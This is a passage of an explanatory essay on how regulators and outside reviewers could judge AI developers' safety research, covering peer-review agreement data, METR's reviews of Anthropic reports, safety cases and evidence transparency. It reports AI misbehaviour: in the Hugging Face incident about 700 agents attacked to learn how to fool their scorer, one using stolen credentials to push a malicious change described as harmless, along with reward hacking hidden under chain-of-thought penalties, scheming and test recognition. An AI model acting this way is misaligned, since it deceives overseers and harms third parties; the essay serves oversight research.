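He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science and a poor one with conceptual research, such as philosophy and attempts to predict the distant future. A lot of alignment research is normal science. For example, researchers have shown that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it misaligned in other ways, and another team could check this result by repeating the training. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists, because they can look at any part of a model and run experiments at the speed of a computer. People are also fairly good at telling whether a mathematical proof is correct.

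Carlsmith's examples of conceptual research include the original proposals for debate, attempts to define agency, descriptions of possible threats, and overall safety strategies. He argues that empirical work can help people evaluate this research, mainly by testing the methods they use to judge it. For example, researchers could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other specialities could reproduce them with the model's help. If a method of supervision worked in this test, people would have some reason to trust it on questions with no known answer.

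Researchers could also plant mistakes in philosophical arguments, find people who miss them, and test whether a new method helps those people catch them. Leike favours planted flaws because researchers know that the altered version is probably worse, even if they don't know how good the original was. He warns that making the flaws look natural is difficult. *Preparing for Automated Alignment*, a blog post, describes a proposal to test safety researchers in this way without telling them which work is faulty. Researchers who missed fairly simple flaws could hardly expect to find subtle ones. The post's author now thinks the plan mostly doesn't work in its current form.

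Even reviewers who caught 18 of 20 planted flaws would have shown only that they can find the sort of flaw people think to plant. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about errors that nobody would think of.

People can also judge research partly by who or what produced it. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The detective assumes that the suspect couldn't have invented such a good story, but a superintelligent suspect could. A reviewer who knows that a researcher is honest only has to look for innocent mistakes. When the researcher is an AI, developers would first have to establish that it is honest, so Carlsmith gives particular importance to detecting and preventing scheming.

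### The judgement inside empirical work

Empirical work rests on conceptual judgement too. Bowkis and colleagues point out that in automated red-teaming, somebody has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to interpret what the model does. A reader who replied to *Alignment is not solved* made a similar point about writing code for an experiment. The programmer decides what to plot and which patterns look interesting, and it isn't practical to double-check every such decision. Many of these decisions won't affect the conclusion, but a reviewer doesn't know in advance which ones will.

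Carlsmith accepts that researchers have to interpret their results, but replies that biologists and physicists do too, and that an interpretation often makes new predictions that researchers can test. In one of his examples, a study found that penalising a model for stating bad intentions in its chain of thought hid its reward hacking without stopping it. Anyone who thought the training had fixed the model would expect the cheating to stop, and researchers can check this by counting how often the model cheats.

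This is a good answer when researchers have another way to find out what the model did. In his talk, Leike described an experiment in which OpenAI researchers trained large models on labels produced by smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. The large models did better than their small teachers on a range of language tasks, but hardly better at predicting which replies people prefer, the task Leike cared about. He said that anyone who saw only the first result would have expected the method to work a lot better. The language tasks were a misleading proxy for predicting preferences, as Bowkis and colleagues would fear, but an experiment exposed the mistake, as Carlsmith would hope. The researchers could catch it because they had correct answers for both.

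Leike's 2026 essay lists several areas of alignment research in which he thinks progress is now measurable. For three of them, including training strong models with weak ones, the measure is the "performance gap recovered". Suppose a small model answers 60% of questions correctly. A larger model answers 80% correctly after training on the right answers, and 75% after training on the small model's answers. The larger model has recovered three-quarters of the gap. Researchers need the right answers to calculate this, so they can only do it for tasks that somebody can already mark. For the alignment of released models, Leike's measure is automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke misbehaviour and another judges what happens. He calls it the best measure available but "very imperfect".

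Carlsmith suggests using tasks people can check to predict how a model will do on tasks they can't. For example, if people can check physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. A good result is evidence that the model will also do well on level 3. But the strength of that evidence depends on whether the step from level 2 to 3 resembles the step from 1 to 2, and nobody can confirm that by checking the level 3 answers. The method also assumes that the model isn't deliberately behaving differently on the problems people can check.

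The objection doesn't show that empirical work is as hard to evaluate as philosophy, because researchers can test many of the judgements in it and do find mistakes. But the last judgement in a safety assessment is whether all these results together show that a particular model is safe. Carlsmith concedes that this makes a safety case at least partly a conceptual project. He is cautiously optimistic that developers can build AI systems that match the best human alignment researchers without major new conceptual advances, but he doesn't assume it.

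He also concedes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and asks whose opinion should define the standard of a top expert. In his experience, some people think conceptual alignment research is basically the only kind that matters, while others think it is basically irrelevant. Someone in the first group could accept every empirical result in a submission and still say the developer had done no important work.

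### What an outsider can check

With access to the model, the data and the code, an outsider can check most of the developer's factual claims. In the invented submission, the outsider can rerun the honesty benchmark, read the 60 failures and test whether the probe catches 95% of the model organism's lies. If the developer submits a proof, a mathematician can check whether the conclusion follows from the assumptions.

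An outsider can also run new tests on the current model. They could try the probe on lies that the developer didn't train in, or plant a flaw in a copy of the model and see whether the red team finds it. If the developer says the model behaves well because it has learned to be honest, the outsider can look for situations in which an honest model would act differently from one that only recognises when it is being tested. These checks require expertise and extensive access, but the outsider can run them without choosing between research agendas.

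The outsider can partly check how well the evidence fits together. They can ask which assumptions the benchmark, the red-teaming and the probe share, request a test that doesn't depend on those assumptions, and recalculate the risk with other people's estimates. If the risk stays low even on a pessimistic estimate, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If it ranges from 2% to 33%, as in the example, the outsider can identify the assumption responsible but may be unable to find out how likely it is to be false. The same is true of the assumption that the probe will work on a much more capable model.

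## How far reviewers agree when they judge the same work

Two outside reviewers with the same access to a developer's submission could run the same checks and still reach different decisions. Researchers in other fields have measured how often this happens by giving the same work to separate groups of reviewers.

### Papers judged twice

In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, tested how far its reviewers agreed by sending about 10% of submissions, chosen at random, to two committees that worked independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that, of the 166 papers that went through the whole process, both committees accepted 22 and both rejected 101. They disagreed on the other 43, or 25.9%.

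The committees would disagree on some papers even if they chose at random. If each accepted 25 of 100 papers this way, the second would, on average, reject three-quarters of the 25 papers the first accepted (18.75) and accept a quarter of the 75 the first rejected (also 18.75), so they would disagree on 37.5% of the papers. The real committees disagreed about 31% less often than that.

How often two panels would disagree by chance depends heavily on the share of submissions that pass. If each panel approved 95% of submissions at random, they would disagree only 9.5% of the time. A regulator with that approval rate could therefore report 90% agreement between its panels even if its reviewers couldn't tell good work from bad.

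NeurIPS repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) found that the two committees disagreed on 203 of them, or 23.0%, compared with the 35.1% expected by chance. Each committee would have rejected about half of the papers the other accepted. The 23.0% figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. Without those papers, the committees disagreed on 26.6%, compared with 38.7% by chance.

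The organisers then showed the chairs who had handled the split papers what the other committee had written. In 48% of replies, the chair called the paper borderline, with no real disagreement. In 45% the chair stood by the original decision, and in 7% the chair said the other committee was right. Some splits arose because one committee noticed an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. In others, experts disagreed about how valuable the contribution was or how much its limitations mattered.

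Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much of the variation in review scores comes from personal opinion. They treated each score as the sum of a paper's quality as all its reviewers saw it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. After they removed the effect of leniency, the other two parts contributed almost equally to the variation (variances of 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion). They suspect that the single score is part of the problem, because one reviewer may give more weight to rigour and another to originality. They suggest scoring such qualities separately and letting the committee decide how to combine them.

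Cortes and Lawrence also warn against pursuing agreement for its own sake, since reviewers can agree and still be wrong. They would rather reviewers' mistakes varied, so that the same type of paper doesn't lose every time. A regulator that trained all its reviewers to apply one camp's assumptions would make more consistent decisions but lose this protection.

### Grant applications

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, reproduced the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They gave 25 applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on the research it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish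 the good from the great*, quotes one of the investigators, who was surprised that reviewers were each consistent but differed from one another in how they turned a number of weaknesses into a score.

Agreement was hard to reach in this test because all the applications had eventually won NIH funding, some immediately and some after revision, according to Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding*. Reviewers might agree more when separating strong applications from weak ones. But agreement was also low in another experiment, in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH applications, half of which had failed to win funding.

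Agreement between grant reviewers varies by funder. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* compares funders using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when reviewers give identical ratings and about 0 when one reviewer's rating doesn't help to predict another's. It cites average values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation, and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports very high agreement on applications to an EU research programme, but adds that this may partly reflect how good the applications were. When nearly every application gets a high score, the scores will be close together even if reviewers can't tell which application is better.

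Choosing reviewers more carefully may not make them agree much more. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to see how factors such as reviewers' expertise, experience and similarity to one another affected agreement. Most of the effects were small.

Discussion can also make a panel look more reliable than it is. The Marie Curie study cites earlier work in which panel discussions reduced disagreement among members without making the final score more reliable. The members came closer to agreeing on a score, but another panel would have moved towards a different one. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees reached opposite decisions on 24 papers even though each committee was unanimous. Unanimity on a panel reviewing a safety case would therefore be weaker evidence than it seems.

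### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has reviewed several reports in which Anthropic argues that its models pose little risk of catastrophe. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 sabotaging people's efforts was "very low but not negligible". Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what the public would not.

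In early 2026, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to an unredacted version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence "generally clearly represented", but identified places where further analysis would improve the report.

METR was more critical of another Anthropic argument, which claimed that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. After seeing unpublished material from Anthropic, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this claim. METR published both the original review and an updated version, and METR (2026) says that it expected Anthropic to change the public report along the lines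 anticipated in the update.

A reviewer can find an argument inadequate without having a better estimate of the risk, just as an examiner can reject a flawed proof of a true theorem. To do this, METR had to compare a conclusion with the evidence for it, but didn't have to choose between Garriga-Alonso's and Hubinger's views of future models. The comparison still requires some judgement, because reviewers can differ over how much evidence a claim of "very low" risk requires.

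Each of these reviews gives one organisation's verdict, so none shows whether a second reviewer would have agreed. Not every report gets a review of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, one of its oversight bodies, could have requested an external review of the company's August 2026 report but had not.

### The Hugging Face investigation

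METR had different access when it investigated the attack on Hugging Face. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits. They agreed with OpenAI on seven questions covering the models and instructions involved, what the agents did and why, whether the agents collaborated or hid their actions, and whether the test had contributed. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimates was worth about $400,000.

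The investigators received more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. They could question OpenAI's researchers and ask for more data. They could not themselves take data from OpenAI's systems or run the main model involved, which OpenAI had withdrawn from use.

At first they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out that this set was incomplete, and OpenAI gave them a broader one. To test whether the new set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. Another team with the same files could repeat this check and would probably get a similar result.

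The investigators reported that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many agents had been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored them. They already knew how to produce the required answers, but believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers they had obtained improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal answers.

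This account relies partly on AI systems' reading of the evidence. Three investigators had six days to review over a thousand very long transcripts, so they delegated much of the work to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, including leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. METR says it cannot rule out that Sol was deliberately misleading, although it noticed no case of this.

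Reviewers of one episode agreed on what an attacking agent had done but disagreed about how bad it was. The agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as something harmless. The investigators considered this plainly deceptive. One analysis agent failed to say so explicitly, and another thought the first might have overstated how worrying the episode was, since other agents had approved the change.

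OpenAI and the investigators also agreed to leave out several questions, including whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were good enough. Greenblatt's "whack-a-mole" criticism of OpenAI's later fixes, which he made separately, concerns the last question. He could sign a joint account of what happened without his colleagues having to share his view of the fixes.

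OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond the redactions marked in the report. METR admits that, while drafting, it considered whether the report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. It stands by its conclusions, but a regulator with legal powers of access would not have to consider whether companies would invite it back.

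### Seven graders and one average

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is closer to a substantive review of companies' whole safety effort. The institute is a non-profit organisation that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, it compiled evidence on nine AI companies and asked seven people to grade them:

- David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng, who are professors working on AI
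- Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance research centre at Oxford
- Sneha Revanur, who founded Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation

The evidence covered 37 indicators in six domains, from current harms to "existential safety". The graders gave each company a letter grade in each domain and could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute then averaged the grades. Anthropic came first overall with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. In existential safety, Anthropic and OpenAI got the highest grade, a D+, while Google DeepMind got a D and the other six companies failed.

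The Future of Life Institute says the graders' individual marks are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how far the graders agreed. As in O'Brien and colleagues' survey, a middling average could reflect general agreement or a split between high and low marks. Publishing the marks without names would show which, while still giving graders some protection from companies they had marked down.

The index mixes findings that anyone can confirm with judgements that depend on the grader. For example, even a grader who thinks safety frameworks are useless could verify that DeepSeek has not published one. But panellists also called the industry's efforts on existential safety "entirely inadequate", and they questioned interpretability and the monitoring of models' reasoning, arguing that "detection is not prevention". A control researcher could reply that detecting misbehaviour in time often lets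 a developer prevent the harm. More evidence about what companies do would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how much such work is worth.

### Rejecting bad work and ranking good work

Peer reviewers often seem better at recognising weak work than at choosing between strong candidates. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. If the same were true of safety reviews, a regulator could use them to reject bad submissions without having to rank the good ones.

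Chance could explain much of that gap, however, because reviewers who reject most applications will often reject the same ones. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, a second committee would have confirmed 85% of rejections but only 49% of acceptances. If both committees had chosen papers at random at the same acceptance rate, the second would have confirmed 77% of rejections and 23% of acceptances. For both kinds of decision, the real committees had about a third fewer reversals than random selection would have produced.

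Beygelzimer and colleagues provide better evidence by using the committees' recommendations to work out what would have happened if the conference had set a higher or lower threshold for acceptance.

| Papers the conference would accept | Acceptance rate | Accepted papers the other committee would reject | Reduction in disagreement compared with chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those chosen for talks or special mention | 3.1% | 88.8% | 8% |
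| All accepted papers except borderline ones | 16.0% | 63.2% | 25% |
| The papers committees actually accepted | 22.7% | 50.6% | 35% |
| Those plus borderline rejects | 34.4% | 42.7% | 35% |

The committees were hardly better than chance at picking out the very best papers. They were much better at identifying roughly the top quarter, but lowering the standard further didn't improve their performance. When choosing papers for talks, chairs also consider how many people will be interested, not just quality.

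Cortes and Lawrence found a similar pattern when they counted citations several years later. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among the papers the conference accepted in 2014 (0.05), and a weak correlation among the 680 rejected papers the researchers could trace (0.22). One rejected paper collected more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

Unlike a conference, a safety regulator doesn't have to fill a fixed number of places. It can pass every adequate submission or none, and it has little need to know which is best, so low agreement about the top 3% of papers is a poor reason to give up on review. But even with a lenient threshold, reviewers need to know what they are looking for. NeurIPS also asks reviewers to flag papers that raise ethical concerns. In the 2021 experiment, one set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but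 only three papers were on both lists, compared with an average of about 0.6 if the papers had been flagged at random. Beygelzimer and colleagues attribute the disagreement to uncertainty about which papers to flag.

A regulator can reduce disagreement caused by individual error by paying for more reviewers, but this won't settle a dispute between camps. Suppose each reviewer independently makes the right decision 70% of the time and panels decide by majority. Two single reviewers will disagree 42% of the time, two panels of three 34%, and two panels of seven 22%. Now suppose instead that half of the available reviewers belong to a camp that would pass a certain submission and half to a camp that would fail it. Two panels drawn at random from this pool will disagree half the time, whether they have one member, three or seven.

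The experiments on papers and grants don't show which of these examples is closer to alignment. The split over circuit analysis in O'Brien and colleagues' survey suggests that camps account for some of the disagreement, though the experts rated a research area, not a particular submission. A regulator could find out by sending the same safety cases to two panels, as NeurIPS did with papers, but it would have very few to send. If nine companies each submitted four safety cases and the panels split on nine of the 36, the true rate of disagreement could be from about 14% to 41%. The regulator would learn more from the same cases by asking both panels separate questions about factual errors, gaps in the argument and overall adequacy, then comparing their answers.

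A regulator would also need a rule for split decisions. In the 2014 experiment, at least one committee approved 65 of the 166 papers, but both approved only 22. NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee approved, and a conference loses little by publishing a weak paper. A regulator that approves a dangerous model could do far more harm, so it might require approval from both panels. But then a panel dominated by people who share Yudkowsky's view could block every submission.

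As an exception, the conference could reject a paper that one committee had accepted if the other found a fatal flaw, such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix. A similar exception would be useful to a regulator. In 2021, the organisers rejected four papers for this reason. In two more cases, the committees disagreed about whether the flaw was fatal but agreed on conditions for acceptance, and the conference eventually accepted both papers.

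## Quality criteria that do not depend on which agenda is right

A fatal flaw is a good reason to reject a paper because people who disagree about the paper's value can often agree that its main result is wrong. A regulator looking for more criteria of this kind can ask of each one whether an outsider can check it, whether it separates good work from bad, and whether every camp would accept it.

A useful criterion must be checkable by outsiders, relevant to the quality of the research, and acceptable to researchers from different camps. Outsiders can check that a submission has page numbers, and no camp would object, but page numbers don't make research good. Sincere researchers may do better work, but nobody outside the company can check their sincerity. Agent foundations researchers would welcome a rule that all safety research must advance the theory of agency, but few others would accept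 it.

### Counting the effort

The simplest candidate is the share of spending that goes to safety. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023; published in *Science* in 2024) called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. The work to be funded includes oversight, robustness, interpretability, reducing bias, testing for dangerous capabilities and defending against misuse. That list covers several camps, although theoretical work on agency might not fit it easily.

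Companies have made such promises before. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, recalls that OpenAI pledged in 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence, over four years. Outsiders can detect and measure large amounts of computing power, and cloud providers can see whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one. But Gan notes that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research, and that genuine safety research can also make models more capable.

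Suppose a developer spends $10 billion a year on research and development.

| Spending | Amount | Safety share if this row and those above count |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and control | $0.3 billion | 3% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | $0.4 billion | 7% |
| Securing models and test environments | $0.8 billion | 15% |
| Preference training | $2.0 billion | 35% |
| Everything else | $6.5 billion | – |

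The developer spends a third of its budget on safety only if preference training counts as safety work. Preference training, which includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the hardest item to classify because it makes models better behaved and easier to sell. A researcher who expects current methods to be enough might count all $2 billion, while one who expects them to fail might count none.

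The OECD's Frascati Manual, which statistical offices use to measure research spending, can narrow this gap. An activity counts as research and development only if it meets the manual's five criteria. It must be novel (it aims at new findings), creative (it rests on original ideas), uncertain (nobody knows beforehand whether it will work or what it will cost), systematic (people plan it and keep records) and transferable or reproducible (others can use or repeat the results).

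Running last year's preference-training recipe on this year's model is systematic but not novel. An experiment to find out why preference training makes models flatter their users could pass all five tests. If $1.8 billion of the developer's $2 billion goes on the established recipe, that money isn't research, so it comes out of both the safety spending and the total. The safety share is then $1.7 billion out of $8.2 billion, or 21%.

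The tests would also stop a company from claiming credit for rerunning an old benchmark. But they exclude routine security work, which may prevent more harm than many experiments do. They also can't distinguish safety research from capability research. Inventing a cheaper way to train a more likable chatbot would pass all five, so someone still has to judge what the research is for.

The same safety share can also improve safety by different amounts. In Gan's model, safety research does more good when it comes early, because the knowledge reduces every later risk. The source of the computing power also matters, because only taking it from capabilities research, rather than from customers, delays more dangerous models. These results depend on a scenario in which both the risks and the starting safety share of 5% are assumed.

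A spending share is therefore most useful for catching neglect. A regulator could calculate it under each camp's definition and act only when every version is low. A company that spends 2% even under the broadest definition would have little basis for disputing a finding of neglect. But a share between 15% and 35% wouldn't show whether the company's research is any good.

### How researchers do the work

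A reviewer can learn more from how the researchers reached their results. Six practices are useful in almost any empirical science: making a precise claim, predicting the result in advance, testing on material not used in development, letting others reproduce the work, reporting negative results, and naming a result that would show the approach had failed.

Precision comes first because a reviewer can't test a vague claim. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. According to Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six from Apollo Research will spend four months inside the company assessing four claims about subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer:

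- Training did not incentivise it.
- Strong evaluations and red-teaming do not elicit it.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

One confirmed attempt would refute the claim about internal use. The claim about evaluations is harder to refute, because people can argue over which evaluations are strong. The claim about training is harder still, because a reviewer would have to work out what thousands of tasks had actually rewarded.

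Outsiders may be unable to check even a precise figure. On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, under which developers would demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company wants to set common benchmarks partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and lower is better.

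OpenAI has published its models' perplexity over time. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that the figures come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties can't verify them. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

Stating predictions in advance and disclosing failures protect readers from mistaking luck for a real effect. Suppose a team tries 20 useless methods, each with a 5% chance of looking effective in a test. The chance that at least one looks effective is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A reader who sees only that success will be impressed. If the team had to register each method and its predicted result before the test, the reader would also see the other 19. Without such a register, an outsider can't easily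 tell whether a developer has left failures out.

Tests that the developers never trained on catch a different mistake, tuning a method to its benchmark, which Chen and colleagues' agents made with prompt injection. Those agents also had to write up each method before seeing its score, so these practices don't have to slow research much.

These criteria can't catch a failure that nobody thought to test for. OpenAI disclosed in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that employees using a long-running model had seen new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment evaluations had missed. The company paused access, built new evaluations from what it had learned, and restored limited access. Other developers can now look for the same failures. But if a regulator punished OpenAI for the disclosure, companies would have a reason to publish less.

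A failure condition is most useful when it includes a number. A developer might say that it will stop relying on a probe that catches fewer than 80% of the lies told by another team's model organism. Pachocki's promise to withhold scaling had no such number. OpenAI's November proposal would base the first industry threshold on reliable monitoring, but someone would still have to define "reliable".

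Empirical researchers should have little objection to these criteria in principle. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* describes safety research as requiring standardisable measurement, experimentation and testing. The criteria fit theory less well. A mathematician can't run a held-out test on a proof, but can state the theorem and its assumptions precisely enough that a counterexample would refute it. A theorist still clarifying a problem may have nothing to predict yet.

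Interpretability researchers such as Lindsey also worry that fixed targets spoil exploratory work. A regulator can avoid most of this problem by applying the criteria only to results that a developer uses to support a claim about a model.

Soares could accept all six criteria as good science and still think them inadequate, because in his view researchers may discover that an alignment method has failed only when disaster happens.

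### Putting the results into an argument

Good individual results don't show that a model is safe unless someone explains how together they support that conclusion. A safety case is meant to provide that explanation. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposed using them for advanced AI, but said more had to happen before they could substantially inform decisions.

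A safety case can easily leave out the argument that connects its evidence to its claims. Feakins and colleagues, who work on safety assurance and law at the University of York, criticise one published framework in which the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence. Readers have to guess why that evidence would establish the claim.

The invented submission omits the argument that the released model's lies would look, inside the network, like the model organism's. Any reviewer can check whether the developer has stated this assumption and given reasons for it, even if the reviewer disagrees with it.

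A good safety case also records doubts. Safety engineers keep a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong and what the company is doing about each hazard. They call the remaining danger the residual risk, and a named "risk owner" decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it.

Feakins and colleagues give an example in which a model has learned about weapons from its training text, and the developer uses preference training to make it refuse dangerous requests. Some harmful requests still get through, so the developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to reason about safety rules before it answers. The risk owner then decides whether to accept the sycophancy that preference training may have caused. A reviewer needs to know which danger preference training reduced and which it left or created, but doesn't have to classify it as safety or capabilities research.

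OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and Feakins and colleagues describe the remaining scheming as residual risk that a developer might accept. The log would be misleading if it left out that a model may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

No format can determine how much residual risk is acceptable. British safety regulators require risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", so a company may stop when further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Engineers often score a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the severity of human extinction looks infinite, so even a tiny probability gives an infinite score. Someone then has to decide what is reasonable without relying on the score.

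Safety cases can also become what safety engineers call "paper safety", documents that rubber-stamp a decision somebody has already made. Feakins and colleagues think AI safety cases risk this because so many begin at release, when the developer argues that it has found nothing seriously wrong. Aircraft, by contrast, are safe to fly because engineers make careful decisions throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence.

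*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published by OpenAI in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation earlier, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to reason about than aircraft or nuclear plants.

An outsider could check many of OpenAI's proposed measures. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them, hiding models' reasoning from the automated graders that reward them, and blocking further progress when a model's recognition of tests exceeds a set limit. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* adds that a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. Several senior managers would review each safety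 case, and any of them could veto the training. The managers named, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, all work for the company.

The guidelines cover training but not deployment. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could advance to its next stage.

According to Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the guidelines also provide for dissent, including through "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that a project has already failed and write down the likely reasons. These are useful only if staff feel free to write them. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, say in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak openly. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. This is their own account,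 and they acknowledge that other versions are circulating. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he left, also thinks the problem is culture and not a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. A reviewer who reads only the finished file could easily miss such a problem.

Bengio and colleagues argue that safety cases can win support from people who disagree about how advanced AI will become, because a developer with a limited model can show fairly easily that it is safe, while a developer with a powerful one has to show more. This works less well when people disagree about whether anyone can foresee what a powerful system might do than when they disagree about how fast AI will improve. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* objects that any list of worrying scenarios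 would be "incomplete in potentially fatal ways", because some outcomes are impossible to anticipate. Zvi supports OpenAI's guidelines but doubts that even following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### Publishing the evidence

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the discussion of verification has started in the wrong place. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that AI companies' claims about losing control of their systems are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove. She also thinks no company has published claims that cover all the important questions. Even if an auditor confirmed every published claim, the public would still know little about the danger.

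She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence. They would form hypotheses about a risk, look for ways to test them, and publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. She calls this evidence transparency. Readers would have to trust the investigators not to lie, but wouldn't have to trust their scientific judgement, because they could read the evidence and reach their own conclusions.

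Cotra expects three benefits. Companies could learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them, which is hard to arrange privately between competitors. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could help write standards. Everyone could judge the evaluators, so it would be harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one.

Evidence transparency suits a divided field because researchers can publish evidence without first agreeing on what it shows. Garriga-Alonso and Hubinger could read the same transcripts and draw different lessons about the next model. An outsider can check whether the evidence has been published, though not always whether it is complete. Publication also gives people who would recognise bad research a chance to find it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) also identifies the lack of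 transparency at many AI companies as an obstacle to verifying their safety claims.

Companies will withhold some of the evidence. Cotra says that a careful reader of METR's Hugging Face report can interpret it about as well as she can. But the investigators didn't publish their prompts or code, and readers saw only a selection from over a thousand transcripts. Under the rules Zvi quotes for the Apollo assessment, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

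Transparency also conflicts with held-out testing, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data. An outside body could keep the questions secret while it is using them and publish them afterwards.

Apollo's four claims partly address Cotra's complaint about imprecision. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has also argued that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Cotra would like to see more of the evidence first, since nobody can write a sensible standard for practices that outsiders can't see.

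### Every criterion applied to one submission

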